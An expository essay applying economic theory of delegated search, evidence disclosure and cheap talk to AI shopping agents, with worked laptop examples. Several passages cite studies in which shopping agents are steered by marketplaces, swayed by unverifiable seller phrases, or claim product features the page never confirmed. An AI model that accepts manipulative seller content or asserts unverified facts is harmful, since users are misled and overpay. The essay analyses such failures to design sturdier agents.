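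How patient the agent must be depends on its payoffs. If it earns a $50 commission on its favourite laptop and $45 on the next one, it must value a commission one round later at more than 90% of the same commission now. Rounds between a person and an AI agent may take seconds, so this requirement is easy to meet. A system that asks the user before doing anything consequential, as Muse's does, leaves the final decision to a user who can give in. If sellers pay the agent, a cap that the user routinely waives may be little better than no cap.

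### One proposal and a threshold

When the buying agent uses a marketplace, it becomes a principal that delegates its search to the marketplace's ranking. The ranking is biased because the marketplace earns more from some sales than others. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a principal loses by relying on a biased searcher. In shopping terms, their main model works as follows.

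1. The buying agent announces which products it would accept.
2. The marketplace sees $n$ products, drawn independently from a distribution that the agent knows. Each has a value $x$ to the user and a value $y$ to the marketplace.
3. The marketplace proposes one product. The other $n-1$ stay hidden.
4. The agent sees the true $x$ of the proposed product and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects, both sides get zero.

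Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, in their model, asking for ten proposals or a report on the whole catalogue doesn't help the agent. A marketplace that knows the agent's procedure can work out which products it could ever select, then send whatever answers lead to the marketplace's favourite among them. The agent would get the same result by announcing that list of products as acceptable and taking one proposal. This would change if the agent could easily inspect everything on offer. Armstrong and Vickers point out that a principal who knows how many options exist could then demand to see them all and choose for itself.

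In CAVEAT's large catalogue, the steered agent never got past the first page. An agent that behaves like this chooses from the marketplace's shortlist, so one proposal may not be too few, even though a real marketplace shows hundreds of listings.

### Why a threshold secures half

The simplest rule is for the agent to accept any product worth at least a threshold $\theta$ to the user, whatever it is worth to the marketplace. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that with the right $\theta$, the agent gets on average at least half of what it would get by seeing all $n$ products and taking the best. This guarantee holds however badly the marketplace's interests conflict with the user's.

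Their proof relies on prophet inequalities, which compare a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees prizes one at a time, knowing in advance only the distributions they come from, and must either take the current prize and stop or lose it for good. The prophet sees all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

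The two problems connect if the products are lined up in order of the marketplace's preference, with its favourite first. The marketplace proposes its favourite acceptable product, which is the first in line that exceeds $\theta$, and the gambler would have taken the same one.

To see where the half comes from, choose $\theta$ so that the best of the $n$ products, $x_*$, beats it exactly half the time. Write $(x_i-\theta)^+$ for the amount by which product $i$ exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. The best product can't be worth more than the threshold plus all of these excesses together, so

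$$\mathbb{E}[x_*] \le \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[(x_i-\theta)^+].$$

The agent's own average has two parts. Half the time some product passes, and whatever the marketplace proposes is then worth at least $\theta$, which contributes $\tfrac12\theta$. The other part is the excess. For any product $i$, the chance that no other product passes is at least one half, and in that case the marketplace has no alternative to proposing $i$ if $i$ passes. The agent then collects the whole of $i$'s excess. Since the products are independent,

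$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{accepted}}] \ge \tfrac12\,\theta + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[(x_i-\theta)^+] \ge \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x_*].$$

This argument doesn't depend on the order of the line, so it also covers an agent that reads a ranked list from the top and buys the first laptop above its threshold. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, note that the guarantee of one half holds even if an opponent who knows every value in advance chooses the order.

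CAVEAT's agents did worse than this. Under steering, their purchases averaged about 0.26 over all runs, on a scale where the best product scores 1. They settled for laptops that merely met the user's requirements, which amounts to setting a very low threshold. With a higher threshold, they would have gone on to the next page. To set one, they would have needed some idea of what the catalogue contained, since the theory assumes the distribution is known.

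In the worst case, no rule for accepting the marketplace's proposals secures noticeably more than half of what an agent would get by searching for itself. Suppose a laptop worth 1 is always available, and 1% of the time there is also a laptop worth 100, but the marketplace prefers to sell the ordinary one. An agent that searches for itself averages about 2, because it takes the rare laptop when it exists and the ordinary one otherwise. If the agent relies on the marketplace and accepts either laptop, the marketplace always proposes the ordinary one and the agent gets 1. If it accepts only the rare laptop, it gets 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.

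### Better bounds and a worked example

This worst case depends on the marketplace preferring the laptop that is worth less to the user. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees for when the marketplace's values are unrelated to the user's.

| What the agent can assume or see | Rule | Guaranteed share of the best product's average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the two parties' values are related | One threshold | 1/2 |
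| The values are independent | One threshold | 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 |
| The values are independent, and the agent can see the marketplace's value for the proposed product | A threshold that rises with the marketplace's value | About 0.745 when there are many products |

The last figure is multiplied by $1-6/n$, so its proven bound exceeds 0.632 only when there are at least 40 products. Its rule resembles the one for commissions, because the agent demands more of a product when the marketplace would gain more from it. A "Sponsored" label is a rough clue to that gain, so the slight penalty agents in ACES gave it was at least in the right direction.

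Suppose a marketplace has three laptops whose values to the user are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the agent searches for itself, it gets the best of the three, which averages 0.75. If the marketplace instead proposes one and is indifferent, meaning that its preferences are unrelated to the user's, the proposal is as good as a random laptop and averages 0.5 without a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, at least one laptop passes with probability $1-0.5^3 = 0.875$, and the accepted laptop averages 0.75, so the agent averages $0.875 \times 0.75 = 0.656$.

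The threshold helps much more when the marketplace is hostile and always proposes the acceptable laptop that is worst for the user. Without a threshold, the agent gets the worst of the three laptops, which averages 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 raises the average to 0.609.

The threshold in the proof is too strict for this example. It would be 0.794, which the best of three laptops beats half the time. Against an indifferent marketplace, it yields only 0.448, less than the agent would get with no threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg chose that threshold to work for every distribution. An agent that knows its own market should pick the threshold that does best there, about 0.46 in this example.

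### When searching costs money

The marketplace in the basic model sees its $n$ products for free. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also treat a case where both sides know the list of options but not which are feasible, for instance because some of the laptops turn out not to be in stock. Option $i$ is feasible with probability $p_i$, and finding out costs $c_i$. Its priority for the principal is

$$z_i = x_i - \frac{c_i}{p_i},$$

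its value minus the average cost of checks per success. A laptop worth $100 that is in stock a quarter of the time, and costs $5 to check, has a priority of $80. The agent accepts only feasible products whose priority passes a threshold. This again secures at least half of what the best possible search would yield, after subtracting the cost of all checks. If the searcher can check only a limited number of options, the proven share drops to about 0.316.

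Bechtel and Dughmi extend the guarantee to choices of several items, where rules restrict both what the searcher can examine and which combinations the principal can accept. Buying a laptop, a monitor and a bag within one budget is an example. Under many such rules, the principal still secures a constant share of what it would get by searching alone, though smaller than for a single item. According to *Delegated Pandora's box* (2022), the principal sometimes does even better than by searching alone when the searcher bears the cost of exploring, because the principal no longer has to.

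### Several marketplaces and repeated purchases

An agent that consults two marketplaces can make them compete. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies searchers that each propose one option, knowing that only the winner gains anything. If each also knows what the others have found, the searcher with the best option must propose something at least as good as its strongest rival's best option, or lose. The principal therefore gets an option at least as good as the best one held by the second-best searcher. With two marketplaces of three laptops each, drawn as in the example above, this guaranteed value averages 0.643. The agent gets it by accepting the better proposal, without setting a threshold or knowing the distribution.

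Competition helps less when one marketplace has a far better selection than the others, because they can then rarely make a better offer. It can also fail when marketplaces don't know each other's stock. Unless the marketplaces are alike and their interests are unrelated to the principal's, there can be an equilibrium in which each proposes whichever of its products is worst for the principal. Hajiaghayi and Shin report a more encouraging 2025 result by Bechtel and Dughmi for many similar marketplaces, in which the principal's share approaches 100% as their number grows. In practice, the same sellers often list the same laptops on several marketplaces, so adding a tenth probably helps less than these models suggest.

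With a single marketplace, the agent needs to know the distribution and may have to learn it from past purchases. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) lets the principal adjust its acceptance rule from round to round. If the searcher considers only the current round, the principal can learn well enough that its average loss per round relative to the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. A patient searcher can prevent this by hiding good options early, so that the principal concludes they are rare and lowers its standards. If the searcher cares as much about distant rounds as about the present one, no learning method can guarantee that the average loss disappears.

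A large marketplace probably is patient in this sense. It may deal with the same agent software on behalf of thousands of users a day, so losing a few sales in spring matters little if it lowers the agent's threshold by December. If the agent bases its expectations on the marketplace's own proposals, the marketplace can influence that threshold. Prices and specifications from other sources would be a safer basis.

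### When the agent can't see the true value

All these guarantees assume that the agent sees the true value of the proposed product. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption for cases like hiring, where a proposal comes with a CV that is easy to verify. The assumption is reasonable for a laptop's memory if the agent can look up the model number, but much less so for battery life or hinge strength.

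In the example with three laptops, suppose every listing overstates the laptop's value by 0.3 and the agent keeps its threshold of 0.5. Any laptop truly worth at least 0.2 now passes. The probability that at least one of the three passes is $1-0.2^3 = 0.992$, but an accepted laptop is worth only 0.6 on average, so the agent's expected value is 0.595.

| The agent's rule | Indifferent marketplace | Hostile marketplace |
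|---|---|---|
| Sees all three laptops and takes the best | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accepts a proposal truly worth at least 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.609 |
| Accepts a proposal listed at 0.5 or more, with every listing inflated by 0.3 | 0.595 | 0.442 |
| Accepts any proposal | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A threshold on an inflated figure still beats no threshold here. If the agent knew that every listing was inflated by exactly 0.3, it could raise the threshold to 0.8 and recover the full 0.656, though real sellers inflate by different amounts. But if the marketplace can attach any figure to any laptop, every laptop can pass the threshold. Against a hostile marketplace the agent then gets 0.25, less than the 0.5 it would get by ignoring the proposal and buying one of the three listings at random.

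*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a principal who trusts unverified reports can end up with an arbitrarily bad result. Earlier work assumed that searchers report honestly because the principal later learns the truth and can punish a lie, or because lying damages their reputation. A buying agent can return a laptop whose battery fails on first use, but it has much less recourse if the hinge breaks after two years, or if the seller has disappeared by then.

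One response is to ignore reported values. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) models a principal that decides beforehand which options to allow, using only its knowledge of the distribution of values and of the other side's bias for or against each option. A buying agent might, for example, exclude the marketplace's own brands. If the values are independent, a simple threshold policy achieves at least a third of what the best such rule would. But even the best rule can leave the principal far worse off than if it saw every value and chose for itself.

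The agent can also pay to find out the truth. Hajiaghayi and colleagues let the principal inspect any option $i$ at a cost $c_i$, and consider two simple policies when asking the searcher costs nothing. The first ignores the searcher and buys the option with the highest average value, without inspecting anything. The second asks for one proposal, inspects it, and accepts it if its true value passes a threshold. They prove that no policy can achieve more than

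$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i (X_i - c_i)^+\Big],$$

where $X_i$ is the true value of option $i$. Ignoring the searcher earns the whole of the first term, and inspecting one proposal earns at least half of the second. Whichever policy is better in a given market therefore achieves at least a third of the best possible result. Neither is safe as a universal rule. Ignoring the searcher does badly when one good laptop hides among many poor ones, and inspecting does badly when inspections cost more than they save.

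In the three-laptop example, if the marketplace is indifferent, an inspection raises the agent's average from 0.595 back to 0.656, before subtracting the cost of the inspection. The agent pays for an inspection only when it receives a proposal. This happens 87.5% of the time, because a marketplace that expects an inspection has no reason to propose a laptop that will fail. An inspection is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.07, or 7% of the value of the best possible laptop. If the marketplace is hostile, the agent should be willing to pay up to 0.19.

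## Evidence that sellers can withhold but not fake

Before paying for an inspection, a buying agent can ask whether the seller already has proof, such as a signed laboratory report. A report is easy to read once the agent has confirmed it with the laboratory, but it is hard to decide what to conclude about laptops without one.

### Why silence looks bad

Suppose laptop batteries come in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every seller has a report that proves its battery's grade. The agent values a laptop at its battery's grade if the seller shows the report, and otherwise at the average grade of all the laptops whose sellers withhold theirs.

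If no seller shows a report, the agent values every laptop at 3, so the sellers of grade 5 laptops gain by showing theirs. The remaining laptops average 2.5, so the sellers of grade 4 laptops show their reports too. The average then drops to 2 and the sellers of grade 3 laptops follow, and when it drops to 1.5, so do the sellers of grade 2 laptops. Only the sellers of grade 1 laptops stay silent, and the agent correctly values their laptops at 1. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. When it works, the agent learns every laptop's grade even though the sellers care only about their own sales.

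Unravelling depends on the assumptions that sellers can't fake the evidence, that showing it costs them nothing, and that they all want the highest valuation they can get. The agent must also treat silence as a bad sign, and the sellers must know that it does. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) identify another assumption as the key one, that everybody knows the seller has the information.

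Even a modest cost can stop the process early. If showing a report costs a seller the equivalent of 0.6 grades, a grade 2 seller nets 1.4 by showing it and 1.5 by staying silent alongside the 1s. The 2s therefore stay silent, although the 3s still show their reports. Costs also vary between sellers in ways the agent can't see. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about these costs can lead sellers to disclose unfavourable news systematically, so a seller that publishes a mediocre report isn't necessarily making a mistake.

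In some markets, the highest-quality sellers do not disclose their quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat weaker ones did so to stand out from those below them. A famous laptop maker may likewise see no need to provide a report. If the agent has independent evidence about a brand, it should consider that evidence before inferring anything from a missing report.

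### When some sellers have nothing to show

In a 1985 paper on company disclosures, Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that every seller has evidence. A silent seller may then be hiding a bad report or may never have had a report, and the agent can't tell which.

Suppose a laptop's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of sellers hold a report that proves it, regardless of how good the laptop is. Let $s$ be the value the agent gives to a silent laptop. A seller with a report shows it only if the quality is above $s$. The silent laptops are therefore all of those without a report, which average 0.5, plus those with a report and a quality below $s$, which average $s/2$. For the agent's value to be correct on average,

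$$s = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, s\cdot\tfrac{s}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, s}.$$

This simplifies to $s^2 + 2s - 1 = 0$, so $s = \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.414$. Out of 1,000 laptops, 293 are offered with a report. Of the other 707, 500 have no report and 207 have one that the seller is hiding. The agent should value a laptop offered without a report below the average of 0.5 but well above zero, because most of these sellers have no report to hide.

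If a share $p$ of sellers hold evidence, the same reasoning gives

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Share of sellers with evidence | Value of a silent laptop |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.414 |
| 75% | 0.333 |
| 90% | 0.240 |
| 99% | 0.091 |
| 100% | 0 |

Full unravelling is fragile. If only one seller in ten lacks evidence, a silent laptop is still worth 0.24.

The agent therefore needs a rough idea of $p$, which differs from fact to fact. Any seller can weigh a laptop, so a listing that omits the weight probably describes a heavy one, but few sellers have paid for a hinge test, so a missing result is only weak evidence of a bad hinge. The agent should also consider what else the seller has published. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of a firm that operates in Boston and New York but reports only its New York results. A seller that publishes laboratory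 figures for screen brightness and noise clearly has access to a laboratory, so its missing battery figure should make the agent more suspicious than the same omission by a seller that publishes no tests.

### Why a harsher rule doesn't help

An agent could try to make sellers reveal hidden reports by committing to value any laptop offered without a report at zero. Every seller with a report would then show it. But the agent would badly undervalue the laptops that have no report, and this loss exceeds the gain.

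To compare rules, suppose the agent commits to some value $s$ for silence and wants its valuations to be as close as possible to the truth, measured by the average squared error. It makes no error on laptops with a report on show. The average squared error over all laptops is

$$\tfrac12\left[\tfrac1{12} + \left(\tfrac12 - s\right)^2\right] + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{s^3}{3},$$

where the first part comes from the laptops that have no report and the second from those whose sellers hide one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s^2+2s-1=0$ again, so the best value to commit to is the same 0.414.

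| The agent's rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignore all reports and value every laptop at 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Believe reports, value silence at 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Believe reports, value silence at 0.414 | 0.057 |
| Believe reports, value silence at zero | 0.167 |

Ignoring the reports is worse than using them, as expected when sellers can't fake them. But an agent that reads reports correctly and assumes the worst when a seller provides none does twice as badly as one that ignores reports.

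Hart and colleagues prove that the two answers coincide in a large class of situations they call evidence games. In one of their examples, a dean wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. In equilibrium, professors with good news show it and get 90, and the rest say nothing and get 50. Professors with bad news would reveal it only if the dean paid more for bad news than for silence. But they are worth less than the professors without evidence, so paying them more would move both groups' pay further from what they are worth. The dean therefore does no better by committing to a pay scale in advance.

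Hart and colleagues need the following conditions:

- A seller can always show all of its evidence, and can pass for any seller whose evidence is a part of its own.
- Every seller wants the highest possible valuation, whatever its evidence.
- The agent wants its valuation to be right, and under any belief about the seller there is one best valuation, with the agent worse off the further it moves from there.
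- Telling the whole truth has a tiny advantage. A seller that gains nothing by hiding evidence shows it, and there is a very small chance that any seller shows everything.

The last condition rules out an equilibrium in which the agent ignores verifiable evidence. Suppose some sellers have one good report and one bad one. The agent could suspect that anyone who shows a good report is hiding a bad one, and refuse to raise its valuation. Sellers would then have no reason to show anything, so the agent would never see evidence that its suspicion was wrong. If a few sellers disclose everything regardless, the agent learns that a good report on its own usually comes from a good product. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome by instead requiring that no group of sellers could gain by jointly changing what they disclose.

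Hart and colleagues also apply the result to American law, which bars judges and juries from holding a defendant's silence against them. They conclude that courts should be free to hold silence against a defendant. If they are right, an agent that refuses on principle to infer anything from silence also loses accuracy.

Unlike the dean, who sets one person's pay, a buying agent chooses among many sellers. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) find in *Mechanisms with Evidence* that commitment is also unnecessary in a class of problems with any number of informed parties. These theorems don't cover data that sellers can inflate, where commitment does help.

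They also treat the evidence as given, but real sellers decide whether to get their laptops tested. Suppose a test costs a seller the equivalent of 0.3 in valuation, and the seller doesn't know its laptop's quality beforehand. If nobody tests, the agent values a laptop with no test result at 0.5. A test would then raise a seller's expected valuation by only 0.125, which is less than it costs, so no seller tests. If the agent instead values laptops with no test result at zero, the expected gain rises to 0.5 and every seller tests. An agent with enough buying power to change what sellers do may therefore have a reason to refuse untested laptops, even though a smaller agent with the same rule would only lose good ones.

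### Which facts to demand

Checking evidence takes time, and an agent may be able to verify only some of the facts that matter. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a listener must accept or reject a request whose merit depends on two facts. The listener hears the speaker's case, then chooses which fact to check, and can check at most one.

Suppose a laptop has a battery score and a hinge score, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The laptop is worth buying only if the two scores add up to at least 1. The seller knows both scores. A wrong decision means buying a bad laptop or rejecting a good one.

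| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Buy without checking | 50.0% |
| Check the battery, and buy if it scores at least 1/2 | 25.0% |
| Let the seller state both scores, check one at random, and buy if it is true and the stated scores add up to at least 1 | 25.0% |
| Let the seller choose which score to prove, and buy if it is at least 1/2 | 25.0% |
| Let the seller choose which score to prove, and buy if it is at least 2/3 | 16.7% |

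The random check catches only half of the dishonest sellers, because a seller needs to lie about just one score. The check would work better if the agent could punish a lie, for example by refusing the seller's other products.

Letting the seller choose which score to prove helps only if the agent also requires a higher score. The seller will prove the better one, so the hidden score must be lower. If the proven score is 2/3, the hidden score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the laptop is worth buying only if it is at least 1/3. The chance of that is one half, so the agent should start buying at a proven score of 2/3. The agent has no reason to abandon this rule after seeing the proof. Glazer and Rubinstein show more generally that the best rule for a yes-or-no decision can arise as an equilibrium, without the agent committing to it in advance.

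The two scores in this example matter equally. But if the user mostly cares about working on trains, the agent should ask sellers to prove the battery score, since a seller with a weak battery would otherwise prove the hinge score instead.

### The best of many tests

A true report can still mislead if the seller ran the test ten times and published only the best result. The seller has withheld the other nine results, but the agent may not notice because the listing does contain a battery figure.

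*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results chosen at random. Selecting the highest results can make the evidence more informative. Suppose each battery test has a normally distributed (bell-curve) random error with a standard deviation of one hour.

| Tests the seller ran | Average error of the best result | Spread of that error (standard deviation) |
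|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hours | 1.00 hours |
| 10 | +1.54 hours | 0.59 hours |
| 100 | +2.51 hours | 0.43 hours |

An agent that knows the seller ran ten tests and reported the best can subtract 1.54 hours from that result. This gives a more accurate estimate than one ordinary test would, because the best of ten normally distributed errors varies less than a single error. The average of all ten results would be more accurate still, with a spread of 0.32 hours, so the agent should ask for all ten if it can get them.

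Di Tillio and colleagues find that selection always helps the decision maker under some distributions of test error, including the normal one, and always hurts under others. In a 2017 version of the paper, they show that it can hurt when extreme results are common enough. Suppose a faulty meter reads "20 hours" in 5% of tests, regardless of the battery. If the seller runs 50 tests and publishes the best, the agent sees the false reading 92% of the time, compared with 5% for one random test.

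Even with well-behaved errors, the correction works only if the agent knows how many tests the seller ran. If half of sellers run one test and half run ten, and the agent subtracts the average correction of 0.77 hours from everyone, it undervalues laptops tested once by 0.77 hours and overvalues those tested ten times by the same amount. A laptop tested once can then lose to one tested ten times whose battery lasts an hour and a half less. An agent can reduce the problem by accepting only reports from laboratories that publish every test they run on a product, or that register the number of tests in advance.

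### When rivals fill the gaps

A rival may want to publish what a seller leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when such competition reliably brings out the facts. A sophisticated and well-informed buyer may not need it, because unravelling can be enough even with a single seller. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed buyer, competition is not generally enough. It works when the sellers' interests conflict so that, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

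Two competing laptop sellers come close to meeting this condition. Any fact relevant to choosing between their laptops favours one of them, and that laptop's seller wants it known. If both sellers have access to the facts, even an agent that infers nothing from a seller's silence will hear everything relevant to the choice.

Rivals can also correct for selected tests. Suppose A's seller publishes the best of ten battery tests, and B's seller buys one of A's laptops and publishes the worst of ten. On average, the first figure is 1.54 hours too high and the second is 1.54 hours too low. Averaging them cancels the bias and leaves a spread of about 0.4 hours. The agent can do this without knowing how many tests each seller ran, as long as they ran similar numbers. If B's seller ran 100, the average would be almost half an hour too low.

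Rivals are less likely to expose a laptop's faults in a marketplace with several hundred laptops. B's seller would pay the whole cost of testing A's laptop and gain only a small share of the customers A loses. Sellers also have no reason to expose a fault they all share, such as a defect in a battery that every maker buys from the same factory. The agent should count only verifiable facts, since businesses in the Magentic Marketplace simulation invented scare stories about their rivals. It should read a rival's laboratory report the same way it reads the seller's own, but expect the report to be biased against the laptop instead of in its favour.

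### How people and language models read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for higher guesses and the receiver for more accurate ones, so the game closely matches the example with five battery grades. The main sessions had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds.

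Senders who got no feedback and never changed roles reported 97% of the 5s, 82% of the 3s, 42% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. In theory they should have reported all of the 2s, but receivers were too trusting, which made it profitable to hide them. The right inference from silence depends on what senders actually do. The unreported numbers averaged 1.73, and receivers guessed 2.24 on average, which was 0.51 too high. A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 when a sender was silent would have been 0.73 too low on average.

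Jin and colleagues tried several ways of making receivers more sceptical. Raising the stakes tenfold did not significantly reduce their losses, and neither did showing them how often senders had reported each number. Telling them the true number after every round did work, and in the last 15 rounds those receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46.

A user who buys a laptop every four years gets almost no feedback on how good laptops turn out to be when their sellers withhold information. The developer of a buying agent could estimate this by pooling returns and complaints from thousands of purchases. The developer would learn about a wrong weight sooner than about a hinge that breaks after two years.

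Nobody seems to have published a version of this experiment with language models as receivers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of why shopping agents fail, which suggest that some agents don't notice when information is missing. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyses 69 failed shopping runs and finds that agents repeatedly claim a product has a feature, such as being "pet-safe", that the product page never confirmed. The agent has usually inferred the feature from the product's title. This is worse than assuming average quality when the seller discloses nothing, because the agent assumes the answer the seller would have wanted.

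*ShopSimulator* (2026) finds a related weakness in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes failed to ask the shopper for information it lacked. Newer models may do better at both, but more disclosure doesn't help every model. In simulated trading among AI agents, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) finds that full disclosure raised GPT-6 Luna's gains but lowered GPT-6 Sol's.

Simple instructions may prevent some of these errors. *Sentry* (2026) includes a rule that a shopping agent faced with a missing attribute should "verify it through visible options or choose another candidate" and never claim that the product has the attribute. This is a good rule for facts that nearly every seller can supply, but it would rule out many good laptops if applied to a rare laboratory test.

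### A rule for missing facts

An agent can combine these results into a procedure that doesn't rely on it noticing gaps while it reads a persuasive listing.

1. Before searching, turn the user's request into a list of required facts, and say how each should be measured. For the train traveller, this might be battery life at full brightness, weight, memory and the full price. Including the full price guards against drip pricing, which delayed it in CAVEAT.
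2. For each fact, estimate the range among laptops of this type and the share of sellers that could prove it.
3. Look for each missing fact elsewhere, or ask the seller for it. Treat a figure measured in some other way as missing.
4. Give any fact that is still missing the value that silence deserves, using the share from step 2.

Suppose battery life at full brightness is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 14 hours. If half of sellers could prove theirs, the agent should enter 9.3 hours for a laptop with no test result. If 90% could, it should enter 7.9 hours. In either case, a laptop with a verified 9.5 hours ranks above one with no test result on battery life. An agent that used the average of 10 hours for the missing result would reverse that ranking.

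## Claims nobody can check and tests the seller designs

Much of a typical listing consists of unverifiable claims like "whisper-quiet and perfect for students", which economists call cheap talk. How much the agent can learn from them depends on how far the seller's interests differ from the user's.

### Advice from a slightly biased seller

In the spending-cap example, the right price is equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,500. This time, the seller has a configuration at every price and knows the right one because it has asked about the user's work. It wants the user to spend $100 more than the right price, but no more, because customers return laptops that far exceed their needs. For each side, the harm again grows with the square of the difference between the price paid and the price that side wants.

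The seller can't credibly name the exact price. If the agent believed every claim, a seller that knew the right price was $900 would say $1,000. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium such a seller reveals only which of several ranges contains the right price. Here the most it can reveal is whether the right price is below or above $800, and the agent responds by spending the middle of that range, $650 or $1,150. When the right price is exactly $800, the seller would like the agent to spend $900, which is halfway between those two amounts, so it gains nothing by lying.

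Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, shows that each range in this example must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. A $20 bias allows five ranges, with widths of $40, $120, $200, $280 and $360. With a bias of $250 or more, there is only one range, so the agent learns nothing.

With the $100 bias, the seller's advice cuts the agent's typical error (root mean square) from $289 to $176. Letting the seller pick the configuration under a $1,400 spending cap would cut it to $93. If the agent only takes advice, it will correct for the bias it expects, which gives the seller a reason to exaggerate. The seller has no such reason if the agent has committed to accept any choice up to the cap.

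### A seller who always wants the sale

Most sellers with one laptop to sell want the agent to buy it whether or not it suits the user. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium is then uninformative. If one description led the agent to buy more often than another, every seller would use that description, even those with bad laptops. All the descriptions in use must therefore lead to a purchase equally often, and the agent does just as well by ignoring them.

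If sellers can freely add "Recommended by audio experts", the phrase that made GPT-4o accept a much higher price, a buying agent should give it no weight. Some false claims do have consequences for the seller. A seller that promises 16 gigabytes of memory and ships eight will have to pay refunds and may break the law, but nobody can sue over "perfect for students". The case for ignoring a claim is strongest when nothing that happens after the sale could prove it false.

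### Credible comparisons

A seller with two laptops can credibly say which one is better. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), each laptop's value to the buyer and the value of the buyer's best alternative are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the buyer knows the alternative's value. If the seller says nothing, the agent values each laptop at 0.5 and buys a laptop half the time. If the seller truthfully names the better laptop, the agent values it at 2/3 and buys it two thirds of the time. Naming the worse laptop would give the same chance of a sale, so the seller has no reason to lie. The user's average outcome rises from 0.625 to 0.722.

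Unequal profits make the seller's advice less useful. Wolitzky gives an example based on *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018). Suppose a seller earns 1 on a cheap laptop and 2 on an expensive one. Exactly one suits the user, with equal odds for each, and the agent buys a laptop only if it is at least 75% sure that laptop is the right one. If the agent always followed the advice, the seller would always recommend the expensive laptop. In the seller's best equilibrium, it recommends the expensive laptop whenever it suits the user and a third of the time when it doesn't. The agent follows that recommendation only half the time, so both recommendations earn the seller 1 on average.

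A seller can also compare the features of a single laptop. Suppose the laptop's battery and hinge scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its sales depend four times as much on the battery as on the hinge. The seller can then make either of two credible claims.

| Claim | Agent's estimate of the battery | Agent's estimate of the hinge | 4 × battery + hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
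| "The battery is its strength" | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| "The hinge is its strength" | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

Praising the battery has to make the agent think much less of the hinge, or every seller would do it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a credible comparison of this kind exists whenever the seller knows about at least two features and its motives are known and don't depend on the truth. When sales depend on a weighted total of the features, as here, the seller can reveal almost everything except that total, so the agent can learn what kind of laptop it is but not how good it is overall.

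The comparison is useless to an agent that uses exactly the weights in the table, because the total never changes. It is valuable to an agent whose user cares mostly about hinges, as long as the seller doesn't know that. A buying agent therefore has a reason to hide its user's priorities from sellers.

These comparisons may be fragile. In equilibrium the seller is indifferent between the claims, so a small hidden motive, such as wanting to clear excess stock of one model, could determine which claim it makes. For this reason, Wolitzky doubts that the equilibria are robust. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that some information survives if unexpected motives are rare enough, but in real shops, stock and profit margins change all the time.

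The agent's freedom to walk away can also distort a recommendation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the principal's ranking of the options but doesn't care about the principal's alternative to them. The adviser leans towards options that look better, even when both would prefer another. A seller might recommend a famous laptop over an obscure one that suits the user better, because it expects the agent to walk away from the obscure one.

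### A test designed to be passed

A seller can be more persuasive with a real test than with words if it chooses the test. Suppose 30% of laptops are good, meaning the battery lasts through the user's train journeys, and 70% are bad. A good laptop is worth +1 to the user, a bad one −1, and no laptop 0. The agent therefore buys only if it believes the laptop is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller doesn't know which kind it has. It picks a battery test, runs it and truthfully reports the result.

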